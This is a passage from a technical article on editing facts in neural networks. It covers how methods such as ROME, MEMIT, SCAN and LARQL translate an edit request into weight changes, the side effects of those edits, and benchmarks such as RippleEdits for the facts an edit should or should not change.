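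A better match between the keys wouldn't be enough to carry the English edit over fully to another language. Let *r*₁ be the value change that the English edit writes, *r*₂ the change that the other language needs, and *α* the share of *r*₁ that gets through. The shortfall is *r*₂ − *αr*₁. No value of *α* can supply the part of *r*₂ that is perpendicular to *r*₁, and Verma and colleagues found that this part was large in all the languages and methods they tested.

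### Harmless and harmful ambiguity

Some changes to the weights have no effect on the model's outputs. The standard example is reordering a layer's neurons together with their weights. A layer with 4,096 neurons, the size that Geva and colleagues studied, has 4,096! possible orderings, a number with more than 13,000 digits. If the neurons replace negative inputs with zero, as is common, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones also leaves the outputs unchanged.

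Counting solutions thus overstates the problem. One remedy is to treat all weight settings that compute the same function as a single base state. Reordering neurons then counts as no change, which fits Bancilhon and Spyratos's demand that a request that doesn't alter the view should leave the base unchanged. In practice, though, the order still matters if someone has saved an edit as a matrix to subtract later, because subtracting it after the neurons have been reordered would no longer undo the edit.

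Leaving the number *t* free in the three-weight layer may be harmless or harmful. If no text produces a key with a nonzero third coordinate, all values of *t* give the same behaviour. If Belgium's key is (0, 1, 1), the choice between *t* = 0 and *t* = −2 could decide whether the model starts naming Lyon as the capital of Belgium. The equations for the request are identical in both cases, so an editor has to know which keys real text produces and which answers people will rely on to tell them apart.

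### Where a fact is and where to edit it

The choice of layer is also open. Causal tracing might settle it by showing where the model recalls the fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-weight model, could complete correctly. For each fact and layer, it compared the tracing effect with the success of a ROME edit at that layer. Success was measured as the share of the possible gain in the new answer's probability that the edit achieved.

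At layer 6, ROME's usual layer for this model, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of edited layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. Much of the 94.7% probably reflects poor results at the last layer, because average success was above 96% at every other layer tested. The finding held for other editing methods, for paraphrase and neighbourhood scores, and for GPT-2 XL.

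The researchers then made the editing task more like tracing, for example by adding noise to the subject and training the model to give the true answer anyway. Even then, tracing explained only about 3% more of the variation. They suggest this is because many layers could store a fact "and it happens that some do".

This is what one would expect if the layer is another free choice. Tracing shows the current base state, namely where information about the fact passes through now. A translation only has to produce the requested view, and it can do so from a place that the old fact never used. In the small company, knowing that Ann works in Sales doesn't determine whether the software should move her or replace her manager. The result covers short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion weights, so it may not hold for much larger models. Tracing still has some use, since it pointed researchers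 to the subject's last token, where ROME does work better than at other tokens.

### Beyond one linear layer

The exact condition depends on fixed keys and a single matrix, and a whole model has neither.

Protecting France's other facts is difficult even inside the edited layer. ROME reads the key for France at the last token of the subject, often before the prompt has mentioned capitals or languages, and all of France's facts then share roughly the same key. Adding "France's language" to the protected set therefore requires one key to produce both its old output and a new one, which the condition rules out. The edit can still preserve the language, but only if the new value *v*∗ carries the old information about language alongside the new information about the capital, in a form that later layers can separate. Whether it does depends on the search for *v*∗, not on the linear equations, and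 ROME's only safeguard in that search is the penalty on changing what follows "France is a".

Preserving a layer's outputs is also different from preserving the model's answers. If an edit changes only one layer, and that layer's output stays the same at every token of a prompt, the model's answer stays the same. A protected set drawn from other text doesn't ensure this, because each token in the prompt has its own key. The layer's output can also change without changing the answer, since later layers may not be affected by the difference or the top word may still score highest. So an edit that preserves every answer anyone checks may be possible even when the condition rules out an exact edit.

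When an edit spans several layers, changing one layer alters the keys that all later layers receive. MEMIT calculates a target activation for the last of its chosen layers, then edits the layers in order from the first. Each layer contributes an equal share of the remaining difference. After each edit, MEMIT runs the model again to collect new keys. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes the same recomputation. Once layer 7 has changed, layer 8 may no longer receive the keys that an editor protects there.

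The solutions also have a less simple structure when two layers change together. If a tiny model multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b*, and we want the product to be 5, the solutions are *b* = 5/*a*, which form a curve rather than a straight line. We can no longer determine how many solutions there are by counting equations and unknowns, and there is generally no formula for the smallest change.

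An edit that is impossible in one layer can become possible if an earlier layer can change too. With Germany and Spain protected, no change to the three weights could raise the output for France to 5. But suppose an earlier, nonlinear layer can be adjusted so that France's key becomes (1, 1, 1) while the keys for Germany and Spain stay the same. Changing the third weight from 0 to 2 then gives France 2 + 1 + 2 = 5 and leaves Germany at 2 and Spain at 1. Belgium would rise from 1 to 3 unless the earlier layer also changed its key.

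## What happened when models were edited through features and graphs

The clearest example of one request that could be translated into several different weight changes comes from particle physics. Collisions in the Large Hadron Collider produce jets, which are narrow sprays of particles. OmniLearned, a transformer trained on more than a billion jets, can identify the kind of particle that started each one. In *Weight-space programming and mechanistic interpretability for model editing in particle physics*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and Petersen (2026) found that adding a single photon with 0.1% of a jet's momentum, which should make almost no difference, cut the share of W-boson jets that the model accepted from 80% to 54%.

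The flaw came from the training data, where one dataset includes neutral particles below a certain energy and another does not. The model had learned to treat a single neutral particle below that energy as a sign that the jet came from the dataset that includes them, and this outweighed everything else about the jet. The request is to make the model ignore such particles without changing its other responses.

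### One flaw, several repairs

The researchers traced most of the flaw to three attention heads, which they call readers. (An attention head is one of several parallel units that decide which tokens to take information from. Here, each particle is a token.) They trained a sparse autoencoder on the input to each reader. For the strongest reader, they found a feature that was active on every weak particle they added but on only 0.8% of the real neutral particles in the first dataset. They then changed the weights of each reader as follows:

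- *W*′ = *W*(*I* − *αuu*ᵀ)

*W* is the matrix that helps the head compute how much attention each particle gets, *u* is the feature's direction (a vector of length 1), and *α* is the share of the direction to remove. With *α* = 1, the matrix's output no longer depends on the part of the input along *u*. Its output for any input perpendicular to *u* stays the same.

Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues also repaired the model by fine-tuning and by letting AI agents rewrite the weights. The original model scores 1 in both middle columns of the table. A perfect repair would score 0 in the first and 1 in the second, which measures the model's response to real changes in a jet, such as a wider spread of particles.

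| Repair | Response to weak particles | Response to physical changes | Free parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature removed from one reader | 0.53 | 0.81 | 511 |
| From two readers | 0.37 | 0.81 | 1,022 |
| From three readers | 0.11 | 0.78 | 1,533 |
| From three readers, half removed | 0.30 | 0.87 | 1,533 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.06 | 0.90 | 63,240 |
| AI agents (median of three runs) | 0.05 | 1.01 | 10,122 |

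The last column shows how many numbers are needed to describe each change, which can be fewer than the weights it alters. Removing a direction from a reader's matrix can change all 16 × 128 = 2,048 entries, so the three-reader edit may alter about 6,100 stored weights.

The request doesn't specify how many readers to edit or how much of the direction to remove. Someone who mainly wants to fix the flaw would choose three readers at full strength, but someone who needs to preserve the model's other responses might prefer half strength, which leaves more of the flaw but damages them less. Accuracy on ordinary jets doesn't help with the choice, because none of the repairs in the table changed it by more than 0.06 percentage points.

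The loss of physical response is surprising because the feature is so rarely active on real particles. The autoencoder activates it only when a particle resembles a weak neutral one strongly enough. But the edited matrix discards the component along the direction *u* for every particle, including those on which the feature was off, which probably explains part of the loss.

The agents, which were instances of Claude Opus 5.5, took a different approach. They could inspect the weights, do closed-form calculations and make up to 50 queries to a testing tool, but couldn't use gradients. Most of them built a small detector for weak neutral particles from a few neurons in an early layer and hid the detected particles from later layers. None of their edits acted mainly on the strongest reader. As in the experiments on causal tracing, knowing where the model uses some information didn't determine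 where to make the change.

Different runs with the same prompt also produced very different edits. One agent's edit had 142 free parameters and left a response of 0.06 to weak particles. Another's had 10,122, about 70 times as many, and did almost equally well, leaving a response of 0.05.

### How the repairs differ outside the request

All three methods brought the share of accepted W-boson jets back to 78% or 79%, so a physicist who looked only at that number couldn't tell them apart. Other tests could:

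- Fine-tuning and the feature edit also weakened the response to weak charged particles, which nobody had asked for. The agents' edit left it alone.
- Fine-tuning weakened the response to strong photons too, from 1.4 to 0.55 on the classifier's score for a photon of 8 GeV.
- When the researchers trained a new component to estimate a jet's mass, one weak photon shifted its estimate by 10.6 GeV on the original model, by 5.0 after fine-tuning and by 1.1 after either of the other repairs.
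- The model can also generate jets. In the medium-sized version, fine-tuning repaired this part, but two of the three agent runs left the flaw there at full strength.

Neither fine-tuning nor the agents' method is better on every test. The translation a user would prefer depends on which of these other outputs they will need.

Fine-tuning gives the most direct evidence of what happens to behaviour outside the protected set. Its training objective included a term meant to preserve the model's response to physical changes. In an early trial without that term, the response to a change in how a jet's momentum is divided among its particles fell to 0.26 of its original value. Even with the term, the response to physical changes fell to 0.42 when training could change the whole body of the model and its classifier.

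The experiment with agents also varied how much the request specified. Some agents knew only that one very weak neutral particle changes the classification and that the repaired model should ignore such particles. They had to decide what counted as "very weak". Others could look up the desired output for any jet, which was the original model's output with the weak particles deleted from the input. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues measured the distance to those desired outputs on a scale where the original model scored 1. The median was 0.33 for the first group and 0.12 for the second.

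In database terms, the second group received something close to a complete new view, which is how Bancilhon and Spyratos define a request. This helped the agents get the view right but did not determine the base state. The group produced both the 142-parameter edit and the 10,122-parameter edit.

The feature edit depended less on the autoencoder's training run than the seed experiments on language models might suggest. For the strongest reader, training with a second seed produced nearly the same direction in every dictionary with at least 2,048 features, and the edit built from it left a response of 0.54, compared with 0.53 for the first seed. In each of the two smallest dictionaries, the feature appeared with only one of the two seeds. This is weak evidence about features for individual facts, because a feature that separates two whole datasets is probably easy to find.

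The method also became less effective in larger versions of OmniLearned than the smallest one, which has 3.3 million weights. In the medium and large versions, the response to weak particles is spread over more heads. Removing the feature from the readers that the researchers identified left 0.35 of the response in the medium version and 0.58 in the large one, while fine-tuning and the agents left 0.05 or less in both. The large version has about 0.4 billion weights, far fewer than the language models people want to edit.

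### Two ways to weaken the same feature

SALVE, the method for image classifiers, also writes a feature edit into the weights, but with a different formula. Flovik trained an autoencoder on the activations just before a classifier's final layer. The user picks a feature, such as the one most active on images of churches, and asks for it to be weaker or stronger. To weaken it, SALVE multiplies each final-layer weight by

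- max(0, 1 − *α*|*c*ⱼ|)

where *c*ⱼ is how much the feature contributes to the activation's *j*-th number and *α* is again a strength that the user chooses. To strengthen the feature, the minus sign becomes a plus.

This is a different operation from removing a direction, even when the feature and the strength are the same. Take a made-up final layer with two inputs. Its weights for "church" are (3, 1), the feature's direction is (0.8, 0.6), and *α* is 1:

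| | Before | Direction removed | Weights scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights for "church" | (3, 1) | (0.6, −0.8) | (0.6, 0.4) |
| Score for the activation (0.8, 0.6), along the feature | 3.00 | 0.00 | 0.72 |
| Score for the activation (0.6, −0.8), perpendicular to it | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

Removing the direction eliminates the score along the feature and leaves the perpendicular score unchanged. Scaling the weights leaves some of the score along the feature and almost eliminates the perpendicular score. "Turn the church feature off" could mean either edit, so two people who agree on the view, the feature and the strength can still get different weights.

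Scaling had small side effects in Flovik's main tests, which used ResNet-18, an 18-layer image model, with ten classes of images. Weakening the church feature reduced the model's accuracy on churches to almost zero and barely affected the other nine classes. Side effects were larger with 100 classes, where more classes share features. An adapted version of ROME achieved similar results in suppressing a class.

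As the strength *α* rises, accuracy on churches stays almost constant, then falls sharply to near zero and stays there over a wide range of strengths. Before the fall, the weights have changed but nearly all the predictions are the same. Flovik defines a critical strength for each image as the smallest *α* at which the class's score (without its constant term) reaches zero. A request to stop recognising churches therefore sets a minimum for *α* but doesn't determine its value. The curves were similar for ten autoencoders trained from different starting weights, even though their features varied.

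A feature's name can also be a poor predictor of what an edit will do. One feature was active on towers in images of churches and old column-shaped petrol pumps. Weakening it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps, left accuracy on churches mostly unchanged and slightly raised accuracy on chainsaws. Flovik suggests that the model could still use other evidence for churches, such as stained glass, and that it had learned to use towers as evidence against chainsaws. Someone asking for less attention to towers would probably not have predicted these effects.

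### Storing the edit beside the model

SCAN, which selects transcoder features from an attribution graph, stores its edits outside the model as new output vectors for those features. The user supplies a prompt and a new answer. SCAN changes only the features that contributed to the old answer and were active at the subject's last token, and it searches for vectors that make the new answer likely. For each later prompt, it builds another attribution graph and compares that prompt's features with those of the edit. It applies the edit if more than a quarter of the features in the two sets combined appear in both.

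The original weights never change, but the saved vectors are now part of the base state, so anyone who receives only the weights has the unedited model.

For Qwen3 8B, the settings list 300 features, each with an output vector of 4,096 numbers, so the search can adjust more than 1.2 million numbers to edit a single fact. The search's only stated objective is to make the new answer more likely, and that objective has no term for protecting other facts. Protection comes from the comparison that determines when to apply the edit.

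Liu and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another (in batches of 100 where a method allowed it) and then tested them all. These are the results for CounterFact on Llama 3.1 8B:

| Method | Where the edit is | Success | Paraphrases | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN | Beside the model | 100% | 86.7% | 95.1% |
| GRACE | Beside the model | 100% | 1.0% | 99.8% |
| AlphaEdit | In the weights | 97.7% | 39.6% | 45.9% |
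| MEMIT | In the weights | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% |

GRACE stores a replacement activation for each edit and uses it when a new activation is close enough to the stored one. A neighbour passes here if the edit doesn't change the model's top answer. SCAN also did well on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 8B, scoring at least 89% on paraphrases and 91% on neighbours.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the methods that change weights, because solving for all the edits jointly, as in the earlier batch experiments, works for far more facts. The table shows that SCAN handles a long sequence of edits well, but not that the weights can't hold 1,000 new facts.

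GRACE almost never applies an edit to the wrong subject, but it also almost never applies one to a paraphrase of the edited prompt. Both results follow from how close an activation has to be for GRACE to apply the edit, which the user's request doesn't specify.

SCAN also needed a careful rule to distinguish paraphrases of the edited prompt from neighbouring facts. When Liu and colleagues compared every feature in the attribution graphs for Qwen3 8B, the edited prompt overlapped slightly more with neighbouring facts (0.30 on average) than with its own paraphrases (0.26). Some of the shared features concerned a general topic. For example, prompts about the native languages of two Dutch speakers both activated features for languages in general. When the researchers kept only the features at the subject's last token, the overlap was 0.59 for paraphrases and 0.16 for neighbours. With a threshold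 of 0.25, this rule correctly classified 99% of the paraphrases and 93% of the neighbours.

This rule identifies the subject, so an edit could also affect other facts about the same person. As with ROME's keys, prompts about a person's language and birthplace may look much the same at the last token of the name, so an edit to someone's native language could also apply when a user asks where they were born. Selecting features by their contribution to the answer may prevent some of these mistakes. CounterFact's neighbours wouldn't reveal the remaining mistakes, because they are facts about other subjects.

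### What an overlay can do that a weight change can't

An overlay is an edit stored beside the model and applied while it runs. Liu and colleagues point out that overlays and weight edits have the same form inside one layer. If *a* is the layer's input and Δ is a change to its weights, the weight edit adds Δ*a* to the layer's output, and an overlay can add the same vector.

A weight change in a linear layer affects every input that overlaps with the edited one, in proportion to the overlap. An overlay applies only when its own condition is met, so it can act fully on one input and not at all on a similar one. It can also make edits that the linear-layer condition rules out, such as changing the output for France in the three-weight layer while keeping the outputs for Germany and Spain unchanged.

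The condition makes the request easier to satisfy but adds another choice. A user who asks for Lyon as the capital of France hasn't said whether "the capital of the country north of Spain" should activate the overlay, so someone has to decide by choosing a threshold. Flovik also gives practical reasons for preferring permanent changes to steering a model as it runs: the edited model needs no extra computation and behaves the same way everywhere it is used.

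### Inserting a fact into a graph

LARQL, a program by Chris Hay, treats a language model as a database more literally than any of these methods. It reorganises a model's weights so that a user can search them as a graph, and its query language has commands such as INSERT and DELETE. *Neuro symbolic reasoning on a AI laptop*, a thread on a Prolog forum, links to Hay's video about it, "LLMs Are Databases - So Query Them" (13 April 2026). The details below come from the company Divinci AI's extended copy of Hay's project, also called *LARQL*.

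A user who asks LARQL to describe France sees a list of edges, including one from "capital" to Paris and one from "language" to French. LARQL gets these edges from the neurons of the feed-forward layers. A neuron's input weights determine which subjects it matches, and its output weights provide the edge's label. (LARQL calls the neurons features, but no autoencoder is involved.)

One of the examples adds the triple (John Coyle, lives-in, Colchester) to Gemma 3 4B. It passes through three stages on its way to the weights:

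1. LARQL allocates a neuron to the new edge, in this case neuron 8,821 in layer 26.
2. It saves the edit in a patch, a small file that works as an overlay on the unchanged weights.
3. If the user gives the command to compile, LARQL writes the edit into a new copy of the model by overwriting columns in the second feed-forward matrix, the same matrix that ROME edits.

In an ordinary database, an INSERT adds a row to a table, but a trained model has no empty rows. The example lists about 348,200 neurons across 34 layers, or roughly 10,240 per layer, so neuron 8,821 must be one the model already had. Compiling the edit replaces whatever that neuron used to add to the model's activations, so an INSERT into the graph becomes an overwrite in the base, and its side effects depend on what the neuron did before.

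The triple doesn't specify the neuron or the layer. A second example adds (Atlantis, capital-of, Poseidon) at layer 24 with a confidence of 0.95 and a strength of 0.30, and spreads the edit over several layers. Its triple doesn't specify any of these settings either. The triple's meaning is also unclear, because read from left to right it means that Atlantis is the capital of Poseidon, but the test that follows is about the capital of Atlantis.

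Divinci AI report that after they compiled an Atlantis edit, the model completed "The capital of Atlantis is" with "Pose", the beginning of "Poseidon", with 56.91% probability. The same model gave Paris 67.34% as the capital of France, and they describe this fact as a preserved neighbour. In the documentation's John Coyle example, Paris gets 97.91% on the same France prompt.

The 30-percentage-point difference between the two figures for Paris does not measure the effect of the Atlantis edit. The figures follow different edits, and the first comes from a compiled model while the second comes from a session with an overlay. There is also no figure for Paris in the first model before the edit. Measuring the edit's effect would require running the prompt on one model immediately before and after compiling, with everything else the same. The 67.34% figure shows only that Paris is still the top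 answer, which could be true even if the edit had a large side effect.

### Deleting a fact from a graph

Divinci AI's *Deleting Paris from a language model* describes the opposite operation on a small Gemma 4 model. The command names the entity "Paris" and the relation "capital", but the user also has to give a layer (27), a neuron (11,179) and a strength (1.0). The patch then changes the first feed-forward matrix, which determines when neurons activate:

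- *G*′ = *G* − *α*(*vv*ᵀ)*G*

Here, *G* is the matrix whose columns are the neurons' input vectors, and *v* is the input vector of neuron 11,179, scaled to length 1.

This is the same operation as in the particle-physics edit, and it affects more than the one neuron. The formula subtracts *α*(*v*·*g*)*v* from the input vector *g* of every neuron in the layer, so only neurons whose input vectors are perpendicular to *v* stay the same. Suppose the chosen neuron has the vector (1, 0) and another neuron has (0.6, 0.8). With *α* = 1, the first becomes (0, 0) and the second becomes (0, 0.8), so the second no longer responds to the first's original direction.

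A narrower translation would set only neuron 11,179's output to zero. Both translations remove that neuron's edge from the graph. The narrow one might leave the model still answering "Paris", because other neurons can supply the same answer. The broad one is more likely to change the answer, but also more likely to affect other facts that use the same direction. The neuron's score on the prompt is about four times the next-highest, which Divinci AI takes as a sign that the feature is isolated. The score measures how prominent the neuron is on this prompt, but not how many other neurons share its direction or which other prompts depend on it.

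An edit can also succeed in the graph but not in the model's answers, or the reverse. LARQL can list the edges by looking up weights, without running the model. For GPT-OSS 120B, whose weights are heavily compressed, Divinci AI warns that the listed edges are noisy and recommends asking the model itself. A user who deletes the edge to Paris and checks the graph still needs to ask the model for the capital of France to see whether its answer changed.

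## Which other facts should change after an edit

A model edited to name Lyon as the capital of France should probably also answer that the French parliament meets in Lyon. This is an entailed change, a change to another fact that ought to follow from the edit. A change that ought not to follow, such as naming a different currency for France, is an unwanted change.

Papers on model editing use "ripple effects" for both entailed changes and unwanted ones, so a large ripple effect is desirable in some papers and undesirable in others. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, use the term for the facts that a model has to add, change or delete to fit an edit. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *RIPPLECOT*, use it in the same sense and try to amplify these effects. Rinberg, Bhalla and colleagues, in *RippleBench*, mean side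 effects, as when removing a model's knowledge of virology also affects its answers about allergies. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) likewise uses the term for effects far outside the facts an editor meant to change. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, separate "positive" from "negative" ripple effects, which correspond to entailed and unwanted changes.

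### The six tests in RippleEdits

Cohen and colleagues built RippleEdits, a benchmark that pairs each edit with questions about nearby facts. They give its size as 5,000 edits, although the three groups they list add up to 4,000:

- 2,000 recent facts, which entered or changed in the public database Wikidata in the 250 days after July 2022, so that older models wouldn't know them.
- 1,000 false facts about random subjects, from obscure to well known.
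- 1,000 false facts about popular subjects, whose Wikipedia pages were among the 1,000 most viewed in at least one month from 2020 to 2022.

To make a false fact, the researchers replaced the true object with one from another fact that has the same relation, so London might replace Paris as the capital of France. For each of 54 relations, they listed by hand the relations that depend on it and wrote rules for working out the new answers. Changing a person's mother, for example, can also change their siblings, aunts and uncles. They took the remaining facts from Wikidata. Each edit has about 19 to 27 questions on average, all within two steps of the edited fact in the fact graph.

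The paper's main example gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe:

| Criterion | Question after the edit | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who is a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe? | Yes, to Prince |
| Compositionality I | What do Prince's siblings do for a living? | Yes, to include Carminowe's profession |
| Compositionality II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Yes, because Prince founded it |
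| Subject aliasing | Who is a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Yes, because this is Prince's full name |
| Preservation | Who is Prince's sibling, apart from Carminowe? | No, still Tyka Nelson |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | No |

Four of the six criteria test whether an edit makes the changes it entails, and two test whether it avoids unwanted ones. A method that changes too little and one that changes too much could therefore get the same average score.

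### Scores from 2023 to 2026

Cohen and colleagues scored only edits that had succeeded, and asked only questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. They tested ROME, MEMIT and MEND, which trains a second network to turn an edit into a weight change. They also tried leaving the weights alone and putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". The table gives accuracy averaged over the three groups of edits. The weight edits are on GPT-2 XL, and the last column is for GPT-3, which has over 100 times as many weights:

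| Criterion | MEND | ROME | MEMIT | Fact in the prompt (GPT-3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | 39.1% | 26.5% | 29.0% | 44.4% |
| Compositionality I | 17.0% | 37.9% | 35.3% | 89.8% |
| Compositionality II | 13.6% | 37.7% | 39.1% | 82.2% |
| Relation specificity | 34.4% | 37.6% | 39.1% | 85.6% |

Subject aliasing was much easier, at 86.8% or more in every setting.

The last row is the most surprising. After a successful ROME edit, GPT-2 XL correctly answered only 38% of the questions about the edited subject whose answers shouldn't have changed. ROME had passed 75% of CounterFact's neighbourhood tests on the same model, but those tests concern other subjects and don't require the model to produce the right name.

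In a fairer comparison, on LLaMA 7B, the prompt still beat the weight-editing method ROME by 29 percentage points on average. ROME scored higher on larger models. Logical generalization was harder for popular subjects. ROME's score on the 6-billion-weight GPT-J fell from 53.8% for random subjects to 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest this is because more facts depend on an edit to a popular subject.

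They also read 200 of ROME's failures on LLaMA and found that most were new errors. The model avoided answering in 45% of them, with phrases such as "a mystery", and gave a wrong object or unrelated text in 34.5%. It kept its old answer in the other 20.5%.

Those scores are from 2023, but newer editing methods haven't solved the problem. In 2025, Park and colleagues tested 100 edits to popular subjects. On logical generalization, their own method, SUIT, scored 26%, AlphaEdit 21% and MEMIT 19%. All three scored zero on Compositionality II. AlphaEdit and SUIT scored 100% on both aliases and preservation, while MEMIT scored 13% on aliases and 7% on preservation.

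In 2026, Huang and colleagues tested five editing methods on GPT-J, measuring facts that should change separately from facts that should stay the same. On average, the methods correctly changed 62.5% of the first group but lost 64.7% of the second. AlphaEdit lost the most, at 71.2%, even though it is designed to prioritize old knowledge. Its protected keys come from general text, while the test questions are about the subject of the edit.

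Methods that supply the new fact as text still outperform weight editing in the most recent comparison. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) tested retrieval, which looks up relevant edits and adds them to the prompt. On Qwen2.5 7B, retrieval scored 0.44 on RippleEdits, against 0.17 for AlphaEdit and 0.15 for ROME. Zhao and colleagues had earlier extended the plain "Imagine that" prompt with worked examples of reasoning from a new fact to its consequences. This raised accuracy on Vicuna 7B from 82.0% to 89.8%, compared with 68.7% for ROME. But on the older GPT-J, the extended prompt did no better than ROME.

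These figures are hard to compare across papers. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* points out that RippleEdits scores cover only the edits that succeeded, so each method is averaged over a different set of edits. In its own experiments, between 18 and 99 of 100 edits qualified. A method that succeeds only on easy edits could look better than one that succeeds on nearly all edits.

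### Nothing keeps the answers consistent

A database can prevent some of these failures. If a table has one row for each country and its capital, the database uses the same row to answer "What is the capital of England?" and "Which country is London the capital of?", so changing the row changes both answers. If a rule forbids two countries from sharing a capital, the database also rejects any change that breaks the rule.

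A language model computes its answer to each prompt from its weights and has no such row or check. A weight change that carries out the request can therefore leave two of the model's answers contradicting each other.

*Untying the Reversal Curse via Bidirectional Language Model Editing* (Ma, Gu and colleagues, 2023) uses a benchmark called BAKE to test whether a model edited in one direction also answers the reverse question correctly. In one item, the edit makes Paris the capital of England. The forward prompt is "Paris is the capital of", and the reverse question is "What is the capital of England?" The edited model passes the reverse test if it gives Paris a higher probability than London.

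On LLaMA 2 7B, ROME passed the forward test for 99.7% of the edits but answered only 0.26% of the reverse questions correctly. The edits barely changed the probability of either answer to the reverse question. When Ma and colleagues asked for a yes or no instead ("Whether the capital of England is Paris?"), the model preferred "yes" 40.8% of the time. They then added terms to ROME's search for the new value to link subject and object in both directions. This raised the yes-or-no score to 42.7% but left the score on the reverse questions at 0.28%.

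Reversing a fact can produce a question with several correct answers. Franz Kafka wrote *The Trial*, but "Kafka has written" could also continue with *The Castle*. Ma and colleagues therefore used only yes-or-no questions for such relations. The capital example doesn't have this ambiguity, since a country normally has one capital.

Even on the forward prompt, an edited model can return to the old answer when other text precedes the prompt. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call this superficial editing. After they edited Llama 3 8B to change the US president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump, the model completed "The President of the United States is" with "Donald Trump". When they put "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" before the same words, it answered "Joe Biden" again.

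They tried three kinds of preceding text. The percentages show how often the old answer came back after edits that had all passed the plain prompt:

| Text before the prompt | ROME | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia summary of the old answer | 55.0% | 52.8% | 72.5% |
| The old answer repeated | 61.7% | 40.2% | 68.2% |
| A question containing the old fact | 38.4% | 37.2% | 34.5% |

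Xie and colleagues built the test set from cases that had already shown the problem, so a random edit would probably revert less often. Some of the effect might also come from the model copying a name it has just read. But the researchers found that certain attention heads in later layers carry the old answer and help bring it back. ROME and its successors change feed-forward layers, so they leave these heads unchanged. The old fact remains in the base state, although the plain prompt doesn't show it.

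A request about one prompt covers only a very small view. Someone who wants the fact itself to change has to include in the request the reverse question, other names for the subject, and the same prompt in misleading contexts. Each of these adds an output that the weights have to produce.

### When protection forbids an entailed change

Suppose Mara is a citizen of Portugal and her main language is Portuguese. A user asks to change her citizenship to Hungarian. Assume for now a strict rule that everyone's main language is the official language of their country.

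A database that enforces this rule can carry out the request only by also changing Mara's language to Hungarian. If an administrator has put her language in a complement that must stay constant, the request isn't translatable, so the software refuses it and the user knows that something is wrong.

An editor working on a language model might protect Mara's language for a good reason, namely to avoid damaging other facts about her. The request, the rule and the protection can't all hold:

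1. The request requires the answer "Hungary" for her citizenship.
2. The rule then requires the answer "Hungarian" for her language.
3. The protected set requires the answer "Portuguese" to the same question.

The earlier conflicts in a single layer came from overlapping keys, and changing another layer could sometimes remove them. Editing more layers can't resolve this conflict, because no model can give both "Hungarian" and "Portuguese" as its top answer to one prompt. But nothing in the weights enforces the rule, so the model can answer "Hungary" to one prompt and "Portuguese" to another, and the edit will still pass the usual tests of success, paraphrases and neighbouring subjects. More effective protection produces this contradiction more reliably.

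ROME's own safeguard, a penalty that keeps the predictions after "Mara is a" close to what they were before the edit, could have a similar effect. "Portuguese" is a likely next word there, so the penalty would favour the old nationality, which the rest of the search is meant to replace.

An editor therefore has to sort Mara's other facts into those that should change and those that should stay before choosing any weights. JNO, a method from Huang and colleagues, lists both kinds of fact for each edit and searches for all the new values together. If the search can't find values that produce the requested answer, or if too many entailed facts fail, JNO makes no change. A database similarly rejects a request it can't translate, but a failed JNO search doesn't prove that no solution exists. Huang and colleagues report gains of at least 7.0% on propagation and preservation in RippleEdits.

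They also derive a version of the earlier limit on weight changes. The more the edited fact's key overlaps with a protected key, the less the edit can change the edited fact's value. ROME uses roughly the same key for all of Mara's facts, so protecting her date of birth, even when that is the correct decision, may severely limit how much an edit can change her citizenship.

### Adding the missing rules

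If the model has no rules that link its answers, an editor can supply them from outside. In *ChainEdit*, Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched Wikidata for relations that often go together and found 3,120 candidate rules. For example, someone's mother is often the spouse of their father. They kept the 180 rules that the language model itself judged to be generally true, then selected from those by hand.

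In one of the ChainEdit paper's examples, the request is to make Carol the father of Alice. ChainEdit finds the rule that a father's spouse is the child's mother, then queries the model for Carol's spouse. If the answer is Mary, it adds "Alice's mother is Mary" to the request. An ordinary editing method such as MEMIT then makes both edits together.

On Llama 3 8B, this raised MEMIT's logical generalization score on popular subjects from 18.6% to 58.7%. Relation specificity also rose, from 38.0% to 41.9%. The share of original edits that succeeded fell from 99.8% to 90.0%, but a version of MEMIT that better handles several edits to one subject kept it at 98.2%.

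The improvement shows that a weight edit can store many facts that follow from the new one if someone lists them. It is weaker evidence that the edited model reasons from the new fact, because ChainEdit works out the consequences before the edit and writes them in one by one. Dong and colleagues also chose rules for the relations that RippleEdits tests, so the gain might be smaller on other relations.

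Some of the original failures could have come from missing knowledge. A model can't work out that a graduate studied in a certain city if it places the university somewhere else. But when the test included only questions whose intermediate facts the model knew, the improved version of MEMIT still scored 19.5% without ChainEdit, compared with 71.0% with it. Stating the intermediate fact in the prompt raised the score without ChainEdit to only 33.1%.

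Rules don't always determine which other facts should change. Dong and colleagues consider the rule that siblings have the same father. If a user makes A and B siblings, the rule allows either B to get A's father or A to get B's. These could be two different adoptions, and they can't both be true. ChainEdit can store both versions of the rule, but a person or another program has to choose between them.

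RippleEdits has the same ambiguity. One of its rules is that siblings have the same mother, yet in its example of relation specificity, Prince's mother should stay the same after he gets a new sibling, Carminowe. Both can hold if Carminowe's mother changes instead, but the request doesn't specify that. Under the rule, protecting Prince's mother selects one of two translations of the request, as a complement does in a database.

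### When there is no single right revision

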